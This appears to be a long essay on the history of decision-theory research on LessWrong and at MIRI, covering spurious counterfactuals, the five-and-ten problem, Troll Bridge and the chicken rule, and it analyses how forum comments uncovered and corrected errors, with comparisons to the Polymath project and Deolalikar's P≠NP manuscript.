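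Eisenstat made these remarks in a Facebook conversation about another forum post, and someone later copied them into the forum's comments. Tsvi BT, another participant, pointed out that an agent using such an ordering would also change its mind in a version of Nesov's coin-toss puzzle where the "coin" is a mathematical fact, and Eisenstat immediately agreed.

### The same fault in logical induction

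In 2016 MIRI researchers introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet. It works like a betting market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders that are often wrong lose their money and influence. Logical induction looked like a promising replacement for Dai's undefined "mathematical intuition".

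In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant described how an agent can keep taking $5 when it could take $10. The agent uses a market to estimate its payoff from each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and makes two conditional bets, that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and that it will get nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet is correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in every later round.

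This is the same problem as the misleading module from August 2010, with a market in place of the module. The market penalizes traders for false predictions only when someone tests those predictions.

One remedy is to make the agent explore, taking each action at random with a small probability ε. The wealthy trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 almost all the time. Garrabrant compared this to the chicken rule and saw two drawbacks: a random action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, and an action taken at random can have different effects from the same action taken deliberately, particularly if someone is predicting the agent.

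He illustrated this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if the market assigns a high probability to it taking the 5. For example, the agent could receive the amount it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it takes the 5.

| Market's probability of the 5 | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
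| 99% | 104 | 109 |
| 1% | 6 | 11 |

The market has no information about when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever action the agent tries. Taking the 10 always looks better by 5. The agent learns to take it, the market's predictions adjust to match, and the agent ends up with about 11 when it could have had about 104. Slepnev had made the same objection to random errors in December 2011.

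Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns an agent that knows a secret bit. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward as long as a powerful predictor, which doesn't know the bit, expects the agent to take the 5 whenever the bit is 0. The agent should take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. But when the bit is 0, the agent has nothing to gain from the 5, so it always takes the 10. Garrabrant compared this to poker, where a player does better by betting in a way that doesn't give away the cards. Dai's 2010 method of choosing a whole strategy would solve the problem, but it needs the agent's beliefs from before it learned the bit, and nobody knew how to get these from a logical inductor.

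In the comments, a reader suggested giving enough money to traders who bet on every action, so that the market always gives each action some probability. Someone replied that this wouldn't hurt the wealthy trader, because its bets are void unless the agent takes the action. Another reader noted that an agent with a halting oracle can avoid the problem without the chicken rule. Someone answered that proofs solve this example, and that a logical inductor would handle it too if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved. The example stands for harder cases, in which the agent can't prove what its actions are worth and has to learn from experience.

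### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski presented Eisenstat's example as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). He credited Eisenstat with the results and thought, but wasn't sure, that the story came from Tsvi BT. The agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. But a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as having an inconsistent proof system. An agent that acts on proofs in PA concludes, by an argument like Eisenstat's, that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it wades.

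Demski objected to the agent's reasoning, in which it is certain of an explosion that wouldn't happen. He compared this to the smoking lesion, where an evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure because enjoying it would be a bad sign. He didn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

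Demski showed that even an agent that can weigh the risk using probabilities won't cross if it follows a certain version of the chicken rule. Under this version, the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

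1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, and suppose that it crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

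The agent is now sure that crossing is bad, so it never crosses. It would give up the 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. Demski reported that when the troll also punishes random exploration, an agent based on logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the proof and stops. He did not include the derivation.

These results put the chicken rule in doubt. Without it, an agent can fall for spurious proofs, but every version of Troll Bridge in Demski's post depends on the agent following some form of the rule. Demski considered giving up the rule, finding a complete theory of counterfactuals, or accepting that some problems are too hard.

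The discussion under the post went on for years and resembled the early LessWrong threads. A commenter, Stuart, pointed out that the original argument depended on what the agent does when it finds no proof. Demski replied in an addition to the post that one can adjust the troll to match the agent. Another reader thought that an agent with some uncertainty would cross. Demski agreed that it seemed so and added the probabilistic version to the post to explain why it wouldn't. The reader went back over the proof, partly accepted it and then doubted it again.

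A different reader found a gap in the original proof. Demski had gone straight from two conflicting statements about crossing to the conclusion that PA is inconsistent, but the conflict shows only that PA proves the agent won't cross. The reader supplied the missing step, which is that PA also proves the agent *will* cross, because the agent crosses only when it finds a suitable proof and PA can check that it found one.

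Demski had compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a good move because only bad players make moves like that. After a long argument, he conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes from yourself after a move that looks bad. He still rejected the circular case, in which the move looks bad only because you expect to play badly after it.

In April 2021 Demski published *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* and asked readers whether he was missing the point and whether they could find decision problems that his view handled badly. He argued that an agent's expectation for an action should equal its conditional expectation given that action, because otherwise someone could offer it a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. He also wanted agents to learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them.

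A commenter on *Troll Bridge* took up the challenge and tried to prove that an agent of this kind would also refuse to cross. Demski replied that the commenter had treated "it is provable that crossing is bad" as though it meant "crossing is bad". The commenter answered, "I messed up on step two". Demski had meanwhile withdrawn one of his objections to the proof. The commenter still found it worrying that an agent would expect a good result from crossing after proving that the result would be bad. Demski said an agent had to accept this to get across the bridge, and that one built as he proposed would never find such a proof.

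### Later threads on the five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency*, the survey by Demski and Garrabrant, introduced many new readers to the five-and-ten problem. In the problem, an agent looks for proofs about what each choice pays. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

On MIRI's blog, Konstantin Surkov asked what was hard about the five-and-ten problem, since any person would take the $10. Demski replied that a person who takes the $10 may have absurd beliefs about what would happen if they took the $5, such as that they must have gone blind. Those beliefs do no harm, but an agent could instead know that it takes the $5 and have absurd beliefs about the $10. Surkov answered that someone who imagines taking the $5 is imagining a different person. They didn't agree, and nobody had found an error on either side.

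In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a newcomer raised a more technical objection. The usual argument includes the step "if it is provable that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 0, then the agent takes the $5". The newcomer replied that the agent may not find that proof first, even if it exists. If the agent instead finds a proof that the $10 is better and stops there, the step is false. The step would hold for an agent that looks only for a proof of that one statement, but such an agent is rigged to take the $5.

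This is correct for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds in favor of either action. Nesov made essentially the same point about Slepnev's example in 2012, and Slepnev made it to gRR about the malicious worlds. But it doesn't apply to the agent in *Embedded Agency*. That agent takes the $10 only if it finds no proof that the $5 is better, so a proof in favor of the $10 doesn't end its search. If the search is long enough to reach the spurious proof, the step holds.

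Neither answer was in the replies. One respondent wrote that the problem is about what an agent should suppose it was thinking in the world where it takes the $5, not about any particular algorithm. The newcomer answered that this was a separate issue and asked again about the step. Another reader argued that an agent has to watch what it does to learn whether it maximizes money. The thread ended without anyone answering the objection.

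Another author proposed a repair in *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*. To evaluate the $5, the agent constructs a copy of itself that behaves normally except that it takes the $5 in this one situation. It then proves how much that copy receives, and does the same for the $10. Both copies give a fixed answer to this choice, so the proofs are very simple and the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The author couldn't find anyone else discussing the idea and hadn't tried it in a theorem prover.

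A commenter agreed that the method solved the five-and-ten problem but called it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory). Replacing yourself with a copy that makes a given choice is the same as setting the choice by outside intervention. The method might therefore fail on the problems that led people to UDT, such as those where the agent may be inside a predictor's simulation. The author replied that the method was only meant to make very simple decisions work, and planned an extension that might cover UDT.

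The author also added a limitation to the post. Suppose an agent and an opponent can read each other's code and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the opponent cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. The agent evaluates cooperation by imagining a copy of itself that always cooperates. The opponent would defect against that copy, because the opponent's choice has no effect on what the copy does. The agent therefore expects the opponent to defect either way, so it defects, and the two miss the mutual cooperation that FairBot achieves with a copy of itself.

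A reader in the August 2010 thread had suggested a closely related repair, replacing the calls to agent() with each possible answer. Nesov's example of a predictor that runs an equivalent program with different code is a problem for both. Another LessWrong member proposed nearly the same repair in a separate post, using a counter to number each decision. A commenter there turned it into code, asked how one step could fail, and then worked out that the method avoids the problem by restoring a separation between the agent and the rest of the world.

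Chris Leong was more skeptical of the whole problem. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* proposed describing decisions in a logic that keeps track of resources. Leong argued in a comment that spurious counterfactuals arise only because people use the "if" of formal logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and that almost any other approach would avoid them. The proposal's author replied that evidential decision theory has the problem too, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no defined expectation for the $10. Leong then accepted that the problem was "broader" than he had realized, but he still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

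In *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, Leong described an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. A brain scan shows that it has pictured 5. If we then suppose that it takes the $10, it must also have pictured 10, so we have to imagine an agent that pictured both. A reader didn't see what this had to do with a game of chicken, or why the agent would picture two numbers. After Leong explained, the reader called it a mental quirk and nothing fundamental. Leong had apologized in the post for having no explanation of the chicken rule to recommend, and said in the comments that he had searched the site and found no good one.

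Authors were still willing to correct their work. In 2022 a commenter objected that the robot in a prize-winning introduction to spurious proofs and Troll Bridge would have to assume its own consistency, which it can't prove. The writer agreed that the passage was badly worded and posted a rewrite in the thread. The commenter accepted that the new version no longer made this assumption, but still had doubts about the proposed solution.

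### Activity since 2025

LessWrong's reference page *Spurious Counterfactuals* still lists building agents that avoid spurious counterfactuals as a goal of embedded agency research. It defines the term more narrowly than the early threads did, as an estimate that undervalues an action and is provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

Little new work on the problem itself seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and no machine-checked proof of Eisenstat's counterexample or of Troll Bridge seems to exist. The dated links to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* give a rough idea of how interest has changed:

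| Period | Links from posts | Links from comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 18 | 4 |
| 2019–2022 | 7 | 0 |
| 2023–2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 0 | 3 |

These figures measure citations of a single post, not how many people read or checked it. They count a few posts more than once because the same text appeared on several sites. More than half of the 41 links date from the first two years. The three most recent are in comments on other subjects. One is under a post about futarchy, a proposal to make policy using conditional prediction markets. In those markets, bets on a policy that nobody adopts are void, just like the wealthy trader's bets on the $10. Another is under a post about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

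People still argue about related questions, as jessicata and loops did in their 2026 posts on functional decision theory. But the commenter who replied to the self-copying proposal began by admitting they did not know what "the people who were more involved at the time" now thought about the five-and-ten problem.

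## Why the early threads found errors

Between August 2009 and August 2014, LessWrong members and their readers exposed at least fifteen flaws in the group's theories and arguments. Most concern what an agent can prove about its own choice, but some are simpler. For example, Slepnev's oracle agent of December 2011 finally takes the action with the highest utility, so it must be able to tell which of two utilities is larger. By late January 2012 a reader had pointed out, in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, that this comparison works for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general. The post also proposed an algorithm that doesn't use an oracle.

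| Claim | Flaw | Who found it, and where | Time to correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can value an action by supposing that it takes it (August 2009) | A bad action then looks as good as the best one | Drescher, comment | Two days | TDT avoids the error if someone supplies a causal graph |
| UDT1 (August 2009) | Identical agents can't settle on different answers | Dai, post | Six months | UDT1.1 |
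| TDT's definition of dependence | A choice seems to change a digit of pi | Drescher, post | Unknown | Two suggested repairs, neither finished |
| A module that believes only true statements is safe | True material implications can mislead an agent | Reader, comment (August 2010) | Unknown | No general repair |
| An agent can reason from an axiom that it maximizes utility (August 2010) | The axiom leads to a contradiction | Reader, comment | Within the thread | Proposer accepted the point |
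| Utility maximizers cooperate even with uneven payoffs (August 2010) | PA would have to prove its own consistency | Slepnev, comment | Within the thread | Proposer marked it as wrong |
| An agent can weight unproved assumptions by length (August 2010) | "False" is a very short assumption | Slepnev, comment | Within the thread | Nesov noted the failure |
| Proof search with a fixed limit (August 2010) | The limit is arbitrary, and removing it lets in spurious proofs | Nesov and Slepnev, list | Eight months in private, sixteen in public | Chicken rule |
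| A wrong proof would make the system inconsistent (December 2011) | It might only make the system unsound | Misha, comment | Within the thread | Slepnev edited the post |
| Slepnev's eight-step argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma (December 2011) | One step would also apply to an agent playing itself | Douglas, comment | Within the thread | Slepnev withdrew it |
| The oracle agent can compare any two utilities (December 2011) | It can't always compare real numbers | Reader, post | At most six weeks | Reader proposed another algorithm |
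| Nobody can plant a misleading proof (Nesov's suspicion, March 2012) | Löb's theorem makes it possible | Slepnev, list | Within the month | Published example |
| gRR's malicious worlds fool the agent (March 2012) | Each supporting proof had a gap | Slepnev, comments | Within the thread | gRR gave up the early versions |
| The order of the chicken rule's checks doesn't matter | Two agents that differ only in this order fail to cooperate | Karl, post (March 2013) | Fifteen months | Slepnev's result covers only identical players |
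| Proof search without the chicken rule | Search order alone can make the agent take the $5 | Benson-Tilsen, MIRI report (August 2014) | 29 months after Slepnev's warning | Exact rule for what the agent chooses |

### How much came from comments

Eight of these flaws came to light in comments, four in posts, two on the private decision theory list and one in a MIRI report. The comments were usually quick, but five of the eight corrected an argument from an earlier comment in the same discussion. In a sixth, a reader rejected an idea they had once held. Misha's comment corrected one word of a post, and only Drescher's directly challenged a theory that its author had set out in a post.

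Flaws in the posted designs took longer to find, six months for UDT1 and fifteen months for the chicken rule. "Comment-driven" is a fair description of how the group repaired arguments, but not of how it repaired its main theories.

Slepnev and Nesov also said openly that several ideas started on the list, including the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* and the proof that a valid argument can mislead an agent. Commenting on Slepnev's public version, Nesov used the wrong letter for one of the programs because he hadn't noticed that Slepnev had changed the terminology since the email. When a commenter in December 2011 suggested two tests for spurious counterfactuals that list members had already discussed, Slepnev congratulated the commenter on reaching them so quickly.

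List members didn't catch every error before they posted. Slepnev published the wrong word that Misha corrected, and he wrote the argument that Douglas refuted. But the list was private, so outsiders can't count the errors its members removed before anyone else saw a draft.

Fifteen cases are also too few to separate one cause from another, and they are not a random sample. They come from threads that people saved, linked to and thought worth discussing, and they don't include errors that nobody noticed. At least two mistakes seem to have lasted: the credit to gRR in *Decision Theories* and the word "only" in Benson-Tilsen's conclusion about the chicken rule. Both concern formal arguments by people who knew the subject well.

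### Short programs

Slepnev's short programs gave readers something specific to question. When gRR posted the first malicious world, Slepnev asked whether the program returned a value in every case. He also asked whether action 2 in another version was supposed to yield 0 or 10, and which it would actually yield. gRR had already added a note to that version, worried that the program could never reach the line that yielded 10. gRR then decided in a second note that it could, and later retracted the comment.

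Another exchange in the same thread went less well. Dmytry suggested, only in words, that an agent should assume a small chance of changing its mind, which would get rid of spurious proofs. Slepnev repeated his objection from December that the random errors of all the copies would have to match. Dmytry said this counted against any theory that couldn't handle slight randomness, because every real machine has some. Slepnev explained the problem again, and the exchange ended without agreement. gRR's proposals were wrong too, but they were specific enough that Slepnev could ask about a particular step and gRR could see that it failed.

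Slepnev thought that writing things out mattered even when the original idea was good. In a March 2012 post about common mistakes in decision theory, he cited Yudkowsky's 2009 remark that one would "formally" write the agent using a Gödelian diagonal, a way of making a formula refer to itself. Slepnev called the idea awesome and said that Yudkowsky's mistake was to declare the problem solved. Anyone who wrote out the formula would immediately have to ask what it did and how to prove it, and Slepnev traced all the group's later work to those questions. He advised taking one more step after everything seemed clear and asking, "Can I make this idea precise?"

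Errors can go unnoticed even in short code. The oracle agent had only three steps, but its problems with real numbers and with the order of the checks were still easy to miss. Drescher's objection, probably the most important of the period, used an example with seven actions and no code. Readers can work through that example completely, as they can with Slepnev's programs.

### Objections that a proof could settle

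Douglas's objection in the thread under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* was hard to dispute because it relied on the fact that agent() equals agent(), not on a judgment about strategy. A commenter then tried to extend one of Slepnev's lemmas to the second action the agent checks. Slepnev said twice that he didn't see how the conclusion followed, then accepted the numbered, eight-line derivation he got in reply. He said the notation had confused him because he had been grouping the symbols differently.

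The method stopped working when the arguments became looser. A later comment described three possible opponents for the agent and argued informally about which would cooperate. Slepnev replied that the conclusions might be right but the proofs were vague, and asked, "Can you debug your reasoning like you debugged mine above?" No one posted a repaired version in the thread.

Readers could settle mathematical disputes on other subjects as well. In the comments on *Original Research on Less Wrong* (2012), an index of the site's research by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), someone asked whether the site did any better than academic science, where, according to a well-known medical paper, most published findings are false. The discussion turned to p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. One commenter wrote that if a study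 has n times as many subjects, a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.05 to the power n. Others objected, and one replied with a counterexample using coin tosses. The probability of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 0.028. Under the commenter's rule, doubling the number of tosses would square that to 0.0008, but the probability of at least 120 heads in 200 tosses is 0.0028. The original comment now has a note directing readers to the correction.

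Another commenter in that thread bet that LessWrong's results in mathematics and logic were valid more often than not. This is plausible, but nobody checked a sample. Proof also couldn't settle all of the group's questions. Participants could agree on what an agent would do in a given program and still disagree about whether the program was a fair test, or whether "if I take the $5" meant what they wanted it to mean.

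### A few regulars

Relatively few people wrote most of the comments and found most of the flaws. Of the 43 comments under Slepnev's example of a misleading proof, Slepnev wrote 16 and gRR wrote 13. Nesov, orthonormal and Dmytry wrote another ten between them, and the remaining four no longer have a name attached. Dai, Drescher, Nesov or Slepnev found the flaw in at least eight of the fifteen cases in the table.

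The regulars kept up long exchanges. gRR's admission of "two errors, even" was the fifteenth comment in a conversation with Slepnev that began with the first malicious world. In *Intellectual progress inside and outside academia*, a Facebook conversation that participants later copied to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that real progress needs four layers of conversation and that journals provide only three. He gave no evidence there for the exact number, but the exchange with gRR illustrates why the number of replies matters, since after three or four Slepnev had only just asked why the statement should be provable.

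In the same conversation, Dai said he thought mailing lists and blogs had let people get slightly further than academics on some philosophical problems, but only when enough hobbyists with the right interests happened to gather in one place, which was rare. In 2002, for example, the programmer Hal Finney wrote that two players who know they are running the same deterministic calculation should both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is close to the idea behind TDT. Another participant replied to agree, but nobody argued about the details, and neither of them took the idea further. Ten years later that participant, who had forgotten the exchange, found it again and mentioned it under Slepnev's post on common mistakes.

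Readers' interest also kept people working. Slepnev wrote under his March 2012 post that academic mathematics was so crowded that probably nobody would read his papers, while his LessWrong posts interested many people. He didn't think he would still be doing the research if readers had responded coldly to one of his early posts.

The group's shared assumptions may also have given it shared blind spots. Slepnev suggested in the Facebook conversation that LessWrong readers weren't necessarily better than academics at understanding UDT. Many had first met the subject in a persuasive post by Yudkowsky about Newcomb's problem, which had already taught them to think about decisions before probabilities. In March 2012 Slepnev had also asked people to stop arguing about assumptions. He said he had wasted months denying the premises of Newcomb's problem, and that comments calling his assumptions unphysical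 or unintuitive never led to interesting conversations. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had made progress by arguing with an assumption of game theory, that the players' choices are independent. The commenter also suggested that people who argued less about assumptions might get better results because they were more intelligent. Slepnev answered that he saw the same difference in his own work at different times. His advice probably helped the group find errors within a model, but it would also have discouraged people from asking whether they had the right model.

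### Readers who asked basic questions

Misha, Douglas and Karl don't appear among the people who built the theories, but each found an error the builders had missed. A newcomer has to work through steps that a regular skips. A question can also lead the author to write a new argument, which may itself be wrong. Slepnev, for example, wrote his eight-step argument to answer a reader's question.

Most basic questions, though, led to clearer explanations rather than corrections. After Slepnev's March 2012 post, a reader with little formal training said they couldn't tell what his posts assumed. Slepnev explained how a program with no input could have a return value worth maximizing, and added that nobody had a rigorous definition of this in general. "I'm only marginally less confused than you about the whole field," he wrote. In August 2010, Slepnev needed three attempts to understand another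 reader's question about how to compare agents. The reader apologized for having spent too long thinking about the subject without having to explain it.

Newcomers also repeated old mistakes. Slepnev complained that they kept rediscovering the same ideas, including using randomness to remove spurious proofs, and that each thought the idea was new. Perhaps few readers felt able to contribute. One commenter under Muehlhauser's index asked, "No help from LW whatsoever?" Someone suggested in reply that judging whether a LessWrong idea was original required expertise in both the site's work and the academic literature.

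Dai defended commenting as a way to do research in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019). He wrote that his best ideas had come from taking part in mailing lists and forums, and that UDT had combined partial ideas from several discussions. When he read a post intending to comment, he easily noticed what he didn't know, and the fear of asking a stupid question made him learn it. This may help explain why the threads had such careful readers. But Dai was writing mainly about how to get ideas, and he warned that he might be an extreme outlier in how easy he found it to write comments.

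### Admitting mistakes and sharing credit

Slepnev, Nesov and gRR conceded errors quickly and often marked them in the original post or comment. This kept later readers from building on bad arguments. It also gave critics a reason to check the arguments, because they could expect the author to listen.

These authors had little to lose by being wrong. Slepnev was a programmer who did the research in his spare time and said he didn't want to be paid for it. On 1 December 2011 he became a research associate of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In a postscript to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that month, he joked that he might now have to be more careful not to discredit the institute with stupid mathematical mistakes. He later made two mathematical mistakes in public and corrected both.

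Care about giving credit probably mattered less. In the comments on his August 2010 post, Slepnev told Nesov that "in matters of ethics and priority, one cannot be too careful." He wanted Nesov or Dai to write about one important idea, that an agent's preferences could be a fixed program that never mentions the agent explicitly, so he left it out of the post. Nesov wrote about it within weeks in *Controlling Constant Programs*, so in this case Slepnev's restraint led to a second post with a harder version of Newcomb's problem. When readers of the oracle post urged him to publish in a journal, Slepnev said that Dai and Drescher should be coauthors.

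But deferring to each other could also slow people down. LessWrong readers had to wait eight months to examine Nesov's chicken rule, though it isn't clear whether concern about priority contributed to the delay. None of the fifteen corrections obviously depended on who got the credit, but people who felt denied credit for an idea might have stopped sharing their drafts.

### The Polymath project

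Two public efforts by professional mathematicians and computer scientists in the same years help test these explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first, the Polymath project, on his blog in February 2009 to find out whether a large group could solve a research problem together in the comments. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is roughly the claim that any sufficiently dense set of long strings over a fixed alphabet contains a certain regular pattern. Mathematicians had proved it in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, and Gowers hoped to find a more elementary proof.

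The work took 37 days, and Gowers and the writer Michael Nielsen counted 27 contributors and about 800 substantive comments. The participants published the proof under a collective name, D.H.J. Polymath. Gowers had asked people to post small, unfinished ideas instead of going away to work alone, and told them that stupid comments were welcome.

Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, who analyzed the project in 2011, found that a small share of participants wrote most of the material, but almost everyone contributed something influential. They thought that leadership was important to the project's success and that it needed to be easier for newcomers to join. This matches the LessWrong threads fairly well, with Slepnev in something like Gowers's role. The project's collective name made individual credit less important, whereas Slepnev was careful to say who had thought of what, so neither way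 of handling credit seems necessary.

The Polymath participants had a large advantage because they already knew the theorem was true. If an argument failed, they could look for another proof. The LessWrong group was still trying to find the right definition of a good decision, so a failed proof might mean that the proof was bad, the agent was bad or the problem was unfair.

### Deolalikar's claimed proof

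The second case began on 6 August 2010, days before Slepnev posted his proof-searching agent. Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P is not equal to NP. It soon spread online, and experts including Terence Tao, Russell Impagliazzo and Ryan Williams discussed it in the comments on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, with a wiki to keep track of the objections.

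Within about a week, they had found serious problems. Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used, identified two major errors in how the manuscript applied it. Others noticed that the overall strategy didn't seem to distinguish hard problems from some that look similar but that computers can solve quickly. An argument that would also prove an easy problem is hard must contain an error, even if nobody has found the faulty line yet. Douglas used the same kind of test on Slepnev's argument sixteen months later.

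Deolalikar posted revisions and said he would answer the objections, but he never produced a proof that experts accepted. The critics found the errors anyway, so this kind of scrutiny can work even if the author doesn't concede in public. The manuscript was also long, but its claim to have solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics attracted enough specialists to compensate.

Slepnev couldn't count on that much attention, which is probably why short models mattered so much on LessWrong. Someone who knew a little logic could read his whole agent and try to break it, whereas only a few people in the world could judge the critical parts of Deolalikar's manuscript. Public concessions probably also mattered more on LessWrong, because the same few people had to keep working together after each mistake.
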